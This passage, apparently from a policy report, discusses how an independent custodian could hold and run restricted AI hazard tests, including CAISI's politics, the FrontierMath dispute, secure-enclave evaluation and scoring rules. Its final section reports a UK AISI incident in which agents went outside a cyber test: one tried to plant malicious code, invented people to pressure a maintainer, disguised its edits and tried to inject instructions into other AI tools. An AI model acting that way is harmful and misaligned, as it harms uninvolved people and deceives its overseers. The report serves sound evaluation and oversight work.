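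Staffing the center would be slow. Only US citizens could get the necessary clearances, and AI companies employ many people from other countries. Hersman proposes a small core of cleared experts, with others given permission to see one sensitive item at a time. The center would also write less classified versions of its findings for wider use. Companies could lend staff on rotation, which would help close the gap between government and industry pay.

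Antitrust law makes competitors nervous about pooling information. Hersman thinks a formal body could manage this if companies gave it anonymised data to combine internally, and she cites a 2014 policy statement in which the US antitrust authorities accepted that well-designed information sharing need not break the law. Export controls are a harder obstacle because they restrict the sharing of information that could help someone make a weapon, which may include findings from hazard tests. A company that passes such a finding to the wrong person risks civil penalties and criminal liability, so the safest course is not to share it. Hersman thinks Congress may have to create an exemption, like the one it gave companies in 2015 for reporting cyber threats.

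Any custodian that received test results from developers, or employed foreign scientists, would face the same problem with export controls. A custodian that copied Hersman's design would also need to change its firewalls and its use of rotating staff. The firewalls would stop the government from using shared threat data, including companies' findings about their models' capabilities, to punish companies. That is a sensible way to encourage reporting, but the custodian's own test results would need an exception, or a regulator might be unable to act on a dangerous result. The rotating staff are a risk because someone on loan from a developer could end up testing their employer's model or a competitor's.

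### Political intervention at CAISI

Public funding protects a host from the companies but leaves it exposed to the government, as CAISI found in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. MeriTalk relays a similar account from *The Washington Post*, that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. But a department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded.

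These accounts agree that Burns lost the post within days and disagree about why. His appointment raised a legitimate question, because he had recently worked for two of the companies he would be testing and might favour them, or seem to. If CAISI had published a rule on past employment and shareholdings, the department could have applied it before choosing him. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether he lost the post because of a concern about conflicts of interest or a grudge against one company.

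In May, according to Transformer, the department removed without explanation a section of its website that described CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Fall left in July after about three months. In an August 13 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the leadership changes, the deleted documents and the halt to publication. The letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one passage and as an ouster in another.

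By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two anonymous former officials who said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more attention and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

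There is no evidence that anyone changed a test result, and two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing models as it always had. But the administration was able to replace the director and erase the public record of the testing agreements within a few months, without a new law. A custodian in the same position could lose its neutrality just as fast. The deleted web page matters because without a list of agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the custodian is treating every developer alike.

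CAISI was also sidelined when its work should have counted most. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on a decision that came out of a struggle among presidential advisers. A host can be good at testing and still have little effect on government decisions.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

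FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when an AI developer funds a test. It is a mathematics test with no information hazard, but its makers kept most of it private to prevent contamination, as a custodian would. Epoch AI, the research organisation that later published Ho and Berg's review, announced it in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email the problems or use online editing tools, so they had good reason to think that no AI company would see them.

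On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged support from OpenAI that Epoch AI had not previously disclosed. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that contributors had not known about the connection.

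Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to all of the problems and solutions except for a set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch AI could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and admitted that it had not done so systematically.

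Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post and said the organisation should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI had not finished the set of 50 when o3 came out, so it could not yet check OpenAI's score independently. Its lead mathematician said he personally believed the score but Epoch AI could not vouch for it.

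Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the company had some reason not to, since it benefits from an accurate measure of its own progress. Commenters on the post pointed out that it could gain an advantage even without doing so. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between small experimental models, while competitors see only a final result. On a hazard test, a developer with the same access could adjust a model's refusals until the model passed those particular questions.

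The developer's ownership of the questions did as much damage here as its funding. Epoch AI ran the test, but the company whose model got the headline score owned the questions and could decide who else saw them. A custodian could take a developer's money on better terms if the developer got no rights over the questions.

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who fund their own evaluators with companies that pay agencies to rate their debt. A rating agency knows that a harsh grade may send the customer elsewhere, and the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged public trust in that system. The comparison fits a market in which developers can choose between several testers. A single custodian would face less of this pressure because developers would have no rival custodian to turn to, but they could still withhold their money or their models.

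### Remedies and how far anyone has tried them

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Developers buying influence | In use at CAISI and UK AISI |
| Pooled funding | One developer having a hold over the host | The AI Safety Fund pools money for safety research; a fund for assessors is still a proposal |
| Disclosure of funders | Hidden influence | Epoch AI promised it after the FrontierMath dispute |
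| Conflict rules | Staff or board members with a stake in the result | Long-standing in finance; mostly proposals for AI |
| Rotation and fixed terms | Testers growing too close to a company; sudden dismissals | Listed companies in the UK must rotate their auditors |
| Separate roles | One body writing the test, marking it and deciding what counts as safe | Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026 |

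*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the clearest proposal for pooled funding. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund managed by an independent nonprofit. The fund, not the developers, would choose and pay the assessors. With annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay between about $10 million and $50 million. A company at the top of that range would contribute five times what CAISI receives in a year and five times as much as the smallest contributor, so the fund would need something like CERN's rule of equal votes to keep larger contributors from having more influence.

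Pooling fees stops a developer from punishing a host by withdrawing its own fee, but it does not address interests that all the developers share, such as wanting tests that few models fail. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate the money by purpose. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues would also have companies commit to several years of funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

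Disclosure takes little effort, and there is some evidence that it survives when others republish the scores. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes FrontierMath scores, notes that OpenAI paid for the test and that only 12 problems are public. Readers can then allow for the conflict of interest, although disclosure does not remove it.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to leave enough qualified people to run the tests. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who own shares in an AI company, since former employees often cannot sell theirs for years, and about assessors who hope for a job at a company they are testing. But much of the expertise is in those companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and a ban on former employees would exclude people like him. A better rule would require staff to sell their shares and stay out of tests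 of a recent employer's models. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

Board seats need similar rules. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues note a persistent concern that public members acquire conflicts of interest over time, which shifts the board's priorities even if the public majority remains. Regular checks of each member's interests would catch more of these conflicts than a fixed quota.

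A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would most directly address what happened at CAISI. These protections would have to be set in law, because a department could abandon its own promise not to dismiss a director at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the center harder to abolish, but legal status alone would not stop an administration from replacing its head.

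Separating the roles is the idea with the most political support. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government decides what counts as safe, licensed private organisations test for it, and developers do neither. Fathom promotes this model, so its account of a growing consensus deserves some caution, though it does report disagreements. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have CAISI license the testers, and Anthropic also favours licensing and pooled funding. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors and have CAISI set only the audit methods. Fathom says OpenAI's version separates the roles least.

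A custodian could apply the same principle internally by having one group write the items and another judge the answers. But judges may misread a result if they do not know how the writers built the test, as Thurnherr and colleagues warn. Good documentation would help, as would letting judges ask the writers questions without revealing which model gave the answer.

### A procedure for choosing a host

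1. Set aside the items that depend on secret intelligence. Only these need a host with security clearances.
2. For the other items, list the hosts that could protect them and could get models from every major developer. If a good candidate lacks the power to obtain models, ask whether government could negotiate access on its behalf, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest.
3. Trace each candidate's money and chain of command. Find out whether it would survive the loss of its largest funder, and who could dismiss its director or stop it from speaking.
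4. Choose the host whose weaknesses have workable remedies, and put those remedies in its founding documents before it receives any items.
5. Make the custodian or a public body the owner of the items. No developer should own them or see them early.
6. Give the writing of items, the judging of answers and the decision about what counts as safe to different people.
7. Agree on the events that would move the items to another host, such as the dismissal of a director without a stated reason, and name the new host in advance.

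Suppose 15 of the 140 restricted items draw on classified intelligence. In the UK, AISI could reasonably hold all 140, since it has the money, the staff and close links to the intelligence services. In the US at the end of 2026, a cleared government host would take the 15. The other 125 would be safer with a nonprofit that runs on public or pooled money, with the government negotiating its access to models. This split would leave two hosts to protect instead of one, and the nonprofit would depend on the government for access to models. If Congress gave CAISI a secure legal basis and a director with a fixed term, the case for keeping the 125 items elsewhere would be much weaker.

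## Running one test on many developers' models

Once a custodian has its test items and a host, it has to run every item on each developer's model in a way that makes the scores comparable. A run has six steps.

1. The custodian and the developer sign an agreement. It names the version of the model, the safeguards the developer will remove, the length of the test and the people who will see the results.
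2. The developer delivers the model, usually by opening an account for the custodian on its own servers.
3. The custodian fixes the conditions, such as the model's instructions and tools, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and computing power.
4. The custodian's software puts every item to the model and saves each answer, including refusals and crashes.
5. Experts or a computer mark the answers against the key.
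6. The developer closes the account, and both sides return or delete what they promised to.

The yoghurt test would take an afternoon because nobody minds who sees the questions. A hazard test tends to stall at delivery, since the test holder and the model developer each have something they will not show the other.

### What developers agree to supply

CAISI's agreements are a working example of the first step. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers often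 supply models with reduced safeguards.

The word "frequently" allows for exceptions, and NIST did not name the developers that supplied such models, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI tested any two rivals' models on equal terms. A custodian could avoid this doubt by putting the same clause in every agreement.

CAISI gets much of its expertise from other agencies through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce it chairs. Members help to write tests, assess risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health among the founding members. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce gives CAISI access to nuclear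 scientists and professional hackers it could not afford to hire, but it also lets more people see the tests and the models' answers.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access that an agreement could give outside evaluators. It bases them on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators without defining the term.

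| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusals, filters switched off on request | Standing instructions, dangerous topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
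| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks its words, and the probability it gives each word | Also detailed settings and test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also a full view of the model's internal calculations | Also the contents of training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

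The 20 days come from the EU code, but actual tests have often been much shorter. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Besides causing delay, a longer window means the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so the tested version may differ from the one it releases.

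More access also creates more risk of leaks and misuse. An evaluator who sees word probabilities can work out some of a model's internal design, and one with a reduced-safeguard model could use it to plan a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several companies will carry know-how from one to another, which a custodian's staff could do every week. They suggest making accounts expire automatically, dividing duties between people and giving each person only the access they need. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes similar recommendations.

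For most hazard tests, a custodian needs AL1 access, which includes models with reduced safeguards, and the ability to train the model further, which AL2 adds. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They found no outside evaluator who had tried AL3, which gives full internal access, on a closed model.

These levels mostly describe what the developer reveals. But a custodian that trains a model further on a developer's servers has to send examples there, and the dangerous examples are the best ones for a hazard test.

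### The double secrecy problem

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for it and can remove its safeguards, so developers keep them on their own machines. The custodian has equally good reasons to keep its test items on its own machines. But a model has to receive a question to answer it, so one computer must hold both the weights and the items during a test.

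Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a frontier model so that the evaluator could keep its questions secret. Evaluators almost always give up that secrecy instead. Several alternatives exist, and they differ in whom the two sides must trust.

#### Queries over the developer's service

The simplest method is for the custodian to send its questions to the model over the internet, as a paying customer would. The developer's computers receive every question in readable form and produce every answer. The custodian keeps the answer key, which helps protect the 90 items in the invented set of 500 whose answers alone were dangerous. But if a reduced-safeguard model answers one of those items correctly, the developer's computers hold something very close to its entry in the key.

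Developers can promise to keep no logs, and contracts can penalise them for breaking that promise. Trask and colleagues point out that accidents can still happen, such as a stray copy of the test ending up in the next model's training data. The custodian could detect this only from a suspiciously good score.

#### Staff on the developer's site

The custodian can instead send people to the developer's offices. This gives them deeper access, since they can study the model's internal calculations without the weights leaving the building. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as escorts, background checks and supervised reading rooms, but these mainly protect the developer. The test items still run on the developer's machines, so the custodian gains little beyond being able to watch.

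The developer also controls what visitors may look at. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI's agents had hacked the platform Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR was investigating an incident, not running a hazard test, but a custodian would have to negotiate its visits in the same way.

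#### A neutral escrow body

In a house sale, an escrow agent holds the buyer's money and the seller's deeds until both are ready. An AI escrow body would take the model's weights from the developer and the test items from the custodian, run the test on its own secure computers, report the score and delete everything. The custodian could act as the escrow body itself.

An escrow arrangement is hard to carry out. The largest models need many linked chips and software that developers have tuned for their own data centres, and the escrow body would have to reproduce this setup for each company. If it served the whole industry, it would hold the weights of every leading model alongside instructions for misusing them, and few targets would be more attractive to a foreign intelligence service. Developers and test owners would also have to take its word that it had deleted their weights and tests.

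Blind testing is easier to organise for harmless tasks. A NIST programme called AITE scores models on unseen data, starting with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

#### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions and scrambling the answers, so that nobody needs to hand anything over. The scrambling uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but recovering the text from the string is practically impossible, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string. Websites use this method to check passwords without storing them.

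In Bricman's protocol, each expert writes questions, hashes the answers and sends the auditor only the questions and hashes. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers. If enough experts answer a question and their hashes match, the auditor publishes it. A developer can then run the test on its own premises, hash the model's answers and count the matches. The auditor never sees a readable answer, so there is no central answer key to steal.

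The yoghurt test shows the method's weaknesses. The right temperature is 43°C, but "43°C", "43 °C" and "about 43 degrees" all have different hashes, so a correct model could score zero. The answer is also easy to guess. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function, which at his suggested settings takes about a minute per guess on one processor core, but someone could still try every whole number from 0 to 100 in less than two hours. He therefore limits the method to answers that are exact and obscure, such as the standard name of a chemical. If there were 10,000 plausible names, trying them all would take a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand cores.

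AI models make guessing easier. A model that finds the right answer only once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of producing it at least once in 300, and anyone can identify the correct attempt by checking each one against the published hash. Bricman acknowledges that this confirmation could be valuable to a malicious person, but argues that the aim is only to make the search take more resources than other ways of getting the information. That defence weakens as computing gets cheaper, and the hashes cannot be recalled once public.

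The more basic objection is that the questions alone can be dangerous. Hashing does not reduce the danger from the ten items in the invented set whose questions are hazardous to read, or from the 40 that together describe a route to harm. Many of the other 90 would call for an explanation of why an experiment failed, which no two experts would word identically. The method also relies on the developer to report its own score honestly. It could work for a small set of short factual questions that are harmless to read.

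### Hardware that proves what it ran

The remaining option is to put the weights and the test items together on a machine that neither side can look into. Some processors have a secure mode, called an enclave, that encrypts everything in the computer's memory so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed certificate containing a hash of the software it is running. The signature depends on a secret number that the manufacturer built into the chip, which makes the certificate very hard to forge.

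Trask and colleagues explain how two parties can use an enclave together. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They write a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and then erases both. Each checks the certificate to confirm that the enclave is running that exact program before sending in a balance. In a hazard test, the developer would send the model's weights, the custodian would send the test items, and only the result would come out.

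In real tests, each side also has code it wants to hide. The developer has its software for running the model, and the evaluator may have a marking method. Neither wants to approve a program it cannot read, since hidden lines could copy its secrets out. Each side can black out parts of its code, but a checking tool makes sure those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Both sides approve the code before the enclave runs it.

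The nonprofit OpenMined tried an early version with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The partners used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for secret material. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. Everyone involved was on the same call and no secrets were at risk, so lawyers and security teams would presumably take far longer to agree on a test of a secret model.

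In 2026, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested whether the method works at a larger scale. Its researchers ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips in secure mode while recording its internal calculations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that this was 33–38% slower than the same run without encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company whose secure platform the trial used, but they also explain the delay. Nearly all of it arose because the recording tool forced the processor to send its instructions one at a time, and each had to be encrypted. Ordinary question-and-answer testing would be about 5–7% slower, which a custodian could easily accept.

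#### The Gemini trial

The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, supplied unused reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects such as hate speech. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

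Google and the evaluators shared less with each other than the two sides had in any earlier outside test of a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written by Google researchers, reports that the company could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. Only AVERI decrypted and marked the answers to its questions, and it took no payment. MINT Research reports that it gave Google a confidential account of the results and that nobody published a score. The trial therefore gives the public evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

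Trask and colleagues report three ways the trial fell short of its design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public components was too much work, so some of Google's code was not checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code, which would have let them confirm what its hash stood for. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

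The last point matters most for a custodian. The secure mode is meant to protect users unless the chip maker and the owner of the computer work together against them. Google owned the computer, checked the certificate and made the model under test. There is no sign that it abused this position, and it had little reason to in a trial of its own method. But a hazard test has to resist cheating by a developer with billions of dollars at stake. The custodian could rent the machine from a cloud company that has no model in the test, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft, and have someone else check the certificate.

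Some dependence on the hardware makers will remain, as *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal for tests of this kind, also notes. Ordinary software mistakes will remain too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes recent break-ins at companies that sell private access to AI models on secure hardware. The attackers got in through badly configured software around or inside the enclave.

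Scale is another problem, because the Gemini trial ran on one chip and the models that most need hazard tests run on many. CAISI is also working on the method and signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

| Method | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the custodian must trust | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
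| Queries over the developer's service | The custodian's staff, with a reduced-safeguard model | The developer, not to keep the questions | Harmless items the custodian will soon replace |
| Staff on the developer's site | The visitors, not to take secrets away | The developer's machines and its choice of what to show | Studying the model's internal calculations |
| Neutral escrow body | The escrow body, with its weights | The escrow body, with its items | Smaller models |
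| Hashed answer keys | Nobody, because it runs the test itself | The developer, to report its score honestly | Short, exact answers to harmless questions |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, the cloud company and the shared code | The same, and more so if the developer owns the cloud | Restricted items |

In all of these except hashing, the developer must also trust the custodian to be competent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note in *P4Bench* that everybody relies on the organiser of any private test to check the questions, run the test, mark the answers and report the scores correctly. They propose cryptographic proofs as a remedy for mathematics tests, but an expert's opinion on a failed virology experiment is much harder to turn into a proof.

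A custodian starting work in 2027 would probably have to use several of these methods. It could run the restricted items on secure hardware if the developer's model fits, and run the other items through the developer's service. If the model is too large, the custodian would have to either show the developer some restricted questions or leave them out. It should make the same choice for every developer so that their scores are based on the same items.

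### Why identical items can give different scores

Suppose a model solves an item one time in ten. The chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 65%. The table compares this model with one that succeeds three times in ten.

| Attempts allowed | Model A (10% per attempt) | Model B (30% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
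| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

If one company reports Model A's result after ten attempts and another reports Model B's after one, A can appear more than twice as capable as B even though it is a third as likely to succeed on each attempt.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model has the same chance on each, which may not be true across a whole test. A model that scores 10% on a hundred items might have a one-in-ten chance on each item, or it might always solve the same ten and never solve the other 90. Ten attempts at each item would raise the score to about 65% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second. The custodian should record the result of every attempt, because a single average cannot distinguish the two cases.

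The best way to score repeated attempts depends on whether an attacker could easily tell which one succeeded. A hacker with ten candidate attacks can run them all on a copy of the target program and keep the one that works, so success in any of ten attempts is a fair measure of the danger. A novice with ten explanations for a failed experiment might need weeks in the laboratory to test each one, so for a biology item the share of single attempts that are right is usually a better measure, unless the model can pick out its best answer.

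Developers do not follow a common rule when testing models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) reports single-attempt scores by default and averages several trials on smaller tests. Comparisons with competitors are looser. For its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), Google measured its own models on one coding test and took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard. It reported competitors' results at their highest reasoning settings where available, and otherwise their best available results. This is ordinary practice for advertising a product, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of two models needs stricter safeguards.

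Attempts are only one of the conditions. A custodian also has to fix:

- the exact instructions and the number of worked examples the model sees;
- how long the model may reason, and how much computing it may use;
- the tools it can call, such as web search or a code editor;
- whether its refusals and filters are on.

Any of these can change a score more than the difference between two competing models. Refusals alone lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench by about 15 percentage points. Tests of agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, have still more settings. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) mentions the scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its actions, and the sandbox, the closed-off computer where the agent works. The sandbox also has to keep the agent from getting out, and UK AISI announced changes to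 its own security in October 2026.

NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", so a custodian could not simply adopt an established standard.

#### Equal conditions or equal effort

If a custodian tests every model with identical prompts and software, the scores may partly measure how well each model suits that setup. A prompt that works well for Anthropic's model may work poorly for Google's, and software written around one company's tools may put another company's model at a disadvantage. The custodian can instead find the best setup for each model separately, which comes closer to what a determined attacker would do. The results then depend on the skill and patience of the people doing the tuning, and if they know one company's models better, those models will look more dangerous.

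The two approaches measure different things, and a custodian can use both. It could first run every model under one fixed set of conditions, then spend equal effort improving each model's setup, and report the two scores separately. Equal effort might mean five working days for two specialists and the same amount of computing. A large gap between the scores would show that the fixed conditions had missed much of the model's ability. The custodian should tune on practice items, because tuning on the real ones will overstate how well the setup works.

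Contact with the developer needs similar limits. Anthropic communicated daily with CAISI and UK AISI at critical stages of their work on its safeguards, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits sustained collaboration with finding more complex weaknesses. A custodian would want that help too. But if one developer sends engineers every day and another answers emails once a week, the more helpful developer will probably get the worse result. The agreement should set the minimum help that every developer must give.

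The custodian also has to limit how many versions each developer may submit. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one company tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best. On a hazard test, a developer could instead pick the version with the lowest score, even without seeing the test items. *CapBencher*, a proposal for protecting test answers, notes that people can overfit to a private test by repeatedly submitting and getting feedback. The custodian could allow one full run and one repeat for each release, record every version, and at first tell the developer only the overall result.

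### Marking the answers and closing the run

A computer can mark multiple-choice questions and software attacks that either work or fail. Longer answers need expert markers, who may become stricter or more lenient over several weeks. If they mark one company's answers in March and another's in June, this drift will look like a difference between the models. The custodian can reduce the problem by hiding the models' names and mixing in some answers from earlier runs for the experts to mark again. If the second marks differ from the first, the custodian can correct for the difference.

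Many evaluators now use an AI model to mark answers because it is fast and cheap. For restricted items, the custodian should run an openly available model on its own machines. Marking them through a developer's service would reveal the answer key to that company, and the company's model might also mark related models too generously.

Before the score is final, the developer should have a chance to point out technical faults. Without revealing the test items, the custodian can tell the developer how many answers were refused, cut short or lost in a crash. If a model crashes on 20 of 100 items, the crashes are not evidence that it can't answer them, so the custodian should rerun those items before reporting a low score.

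Deletion is straightforward on secure hardware, where the memory becomes unreadable once the enclave shuts down, but elsewhere it depends on promises. The developer should delete its logs of the questions, and the custodian should lose access to the reduced-safeguard model on a set date. The custodian needs to keep the transcripts, its only evidence if someone disputes the score, and guard them as closely as the answer key.

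The developer should also keep an exact copy of the version the custodian tested. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators need lasting access to the same model to repeat a run, and developers often replace models within months. A copy also helps when the model changes late in the process, as GPT-6.2 Astra did after SecureBio's test. The custodian can run a small sample of items on both versions and repeat the whole test if the scores differ by more than chance would explain.

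## Keeping the testing site secure and well resourced

A hazard test uses restricted items, a reduced-safeguard model and, in cyber tests, an agent with tools and a goal. A custodian for the whole industry would have all of these on one site for most of the year, and each makes the others more dangerous. A thief who steals an answer key still has to understand it, and a stolen reduced-safeguard model would explain it to them. An agent skilled enough to break into a practice network might also find a way into real ones.

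### Five ways a site can fail

| Failure | How it might happen | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A foreign intelligence service copies test items or model weights | Large or oddly timed transfers out of the network |
| Insider leak | A staff member or visiting expert copies an answer key, or describes it to a friend | People opening items that their work doesn't require |
| Agents acting outside the test | An agent treats real people or systems as part of its task | Network traffic that no task needs; agents cheating in smaller ways |
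| Loss of key staff | The only person who can run a test leaves for a developer | Tests that only one person can run; jobs that stay vacant for months |
| A queue of untested models | Several developers deliver models in the same month | A growing wait between a model's arrival and its first test; reports finished after the release |

A security team would look for thieves, insiders and stray agents. Staff vacancies and testing queues look like ordinary management problems, so people might not treat them as safety problems until a dangerous model has been released untested. A custodian could report the number of vacancies and the length of the queue to its overseers every month.

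Theft matters most if the custodian holds model weights. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a much larger CAISI in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The paper cites researchers at the consulting firm Gladstone AI, who think that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough to stop a determined government. FAS therefore wants a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to the top level of a RAND security scale. Less sensitive tests would run on ordinary computers at the national laboratories. FAS concludes that CAISI should not host weights at all if the government can't build the secure facility in time.

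The same split would suit the invented set, for which writers produced 480 of the 500 proposed items. The 140 restricted items would go into the locked facility and the 340 harmless ones could run elsewhere, so most staff would never need to enter the dangerous part of the site.

### What the agents did at UK AISI

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

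In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to trick other people's AI coding tools into running its instructions.

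The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

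The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 went outside the test in about one run in five, but that rate is an unreliable basis for comparing models. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. All the runs also involved the same kind of task.

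On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been acting outside the test, unnoticed, since July 25. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's network, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test itself.

#### Why it happened

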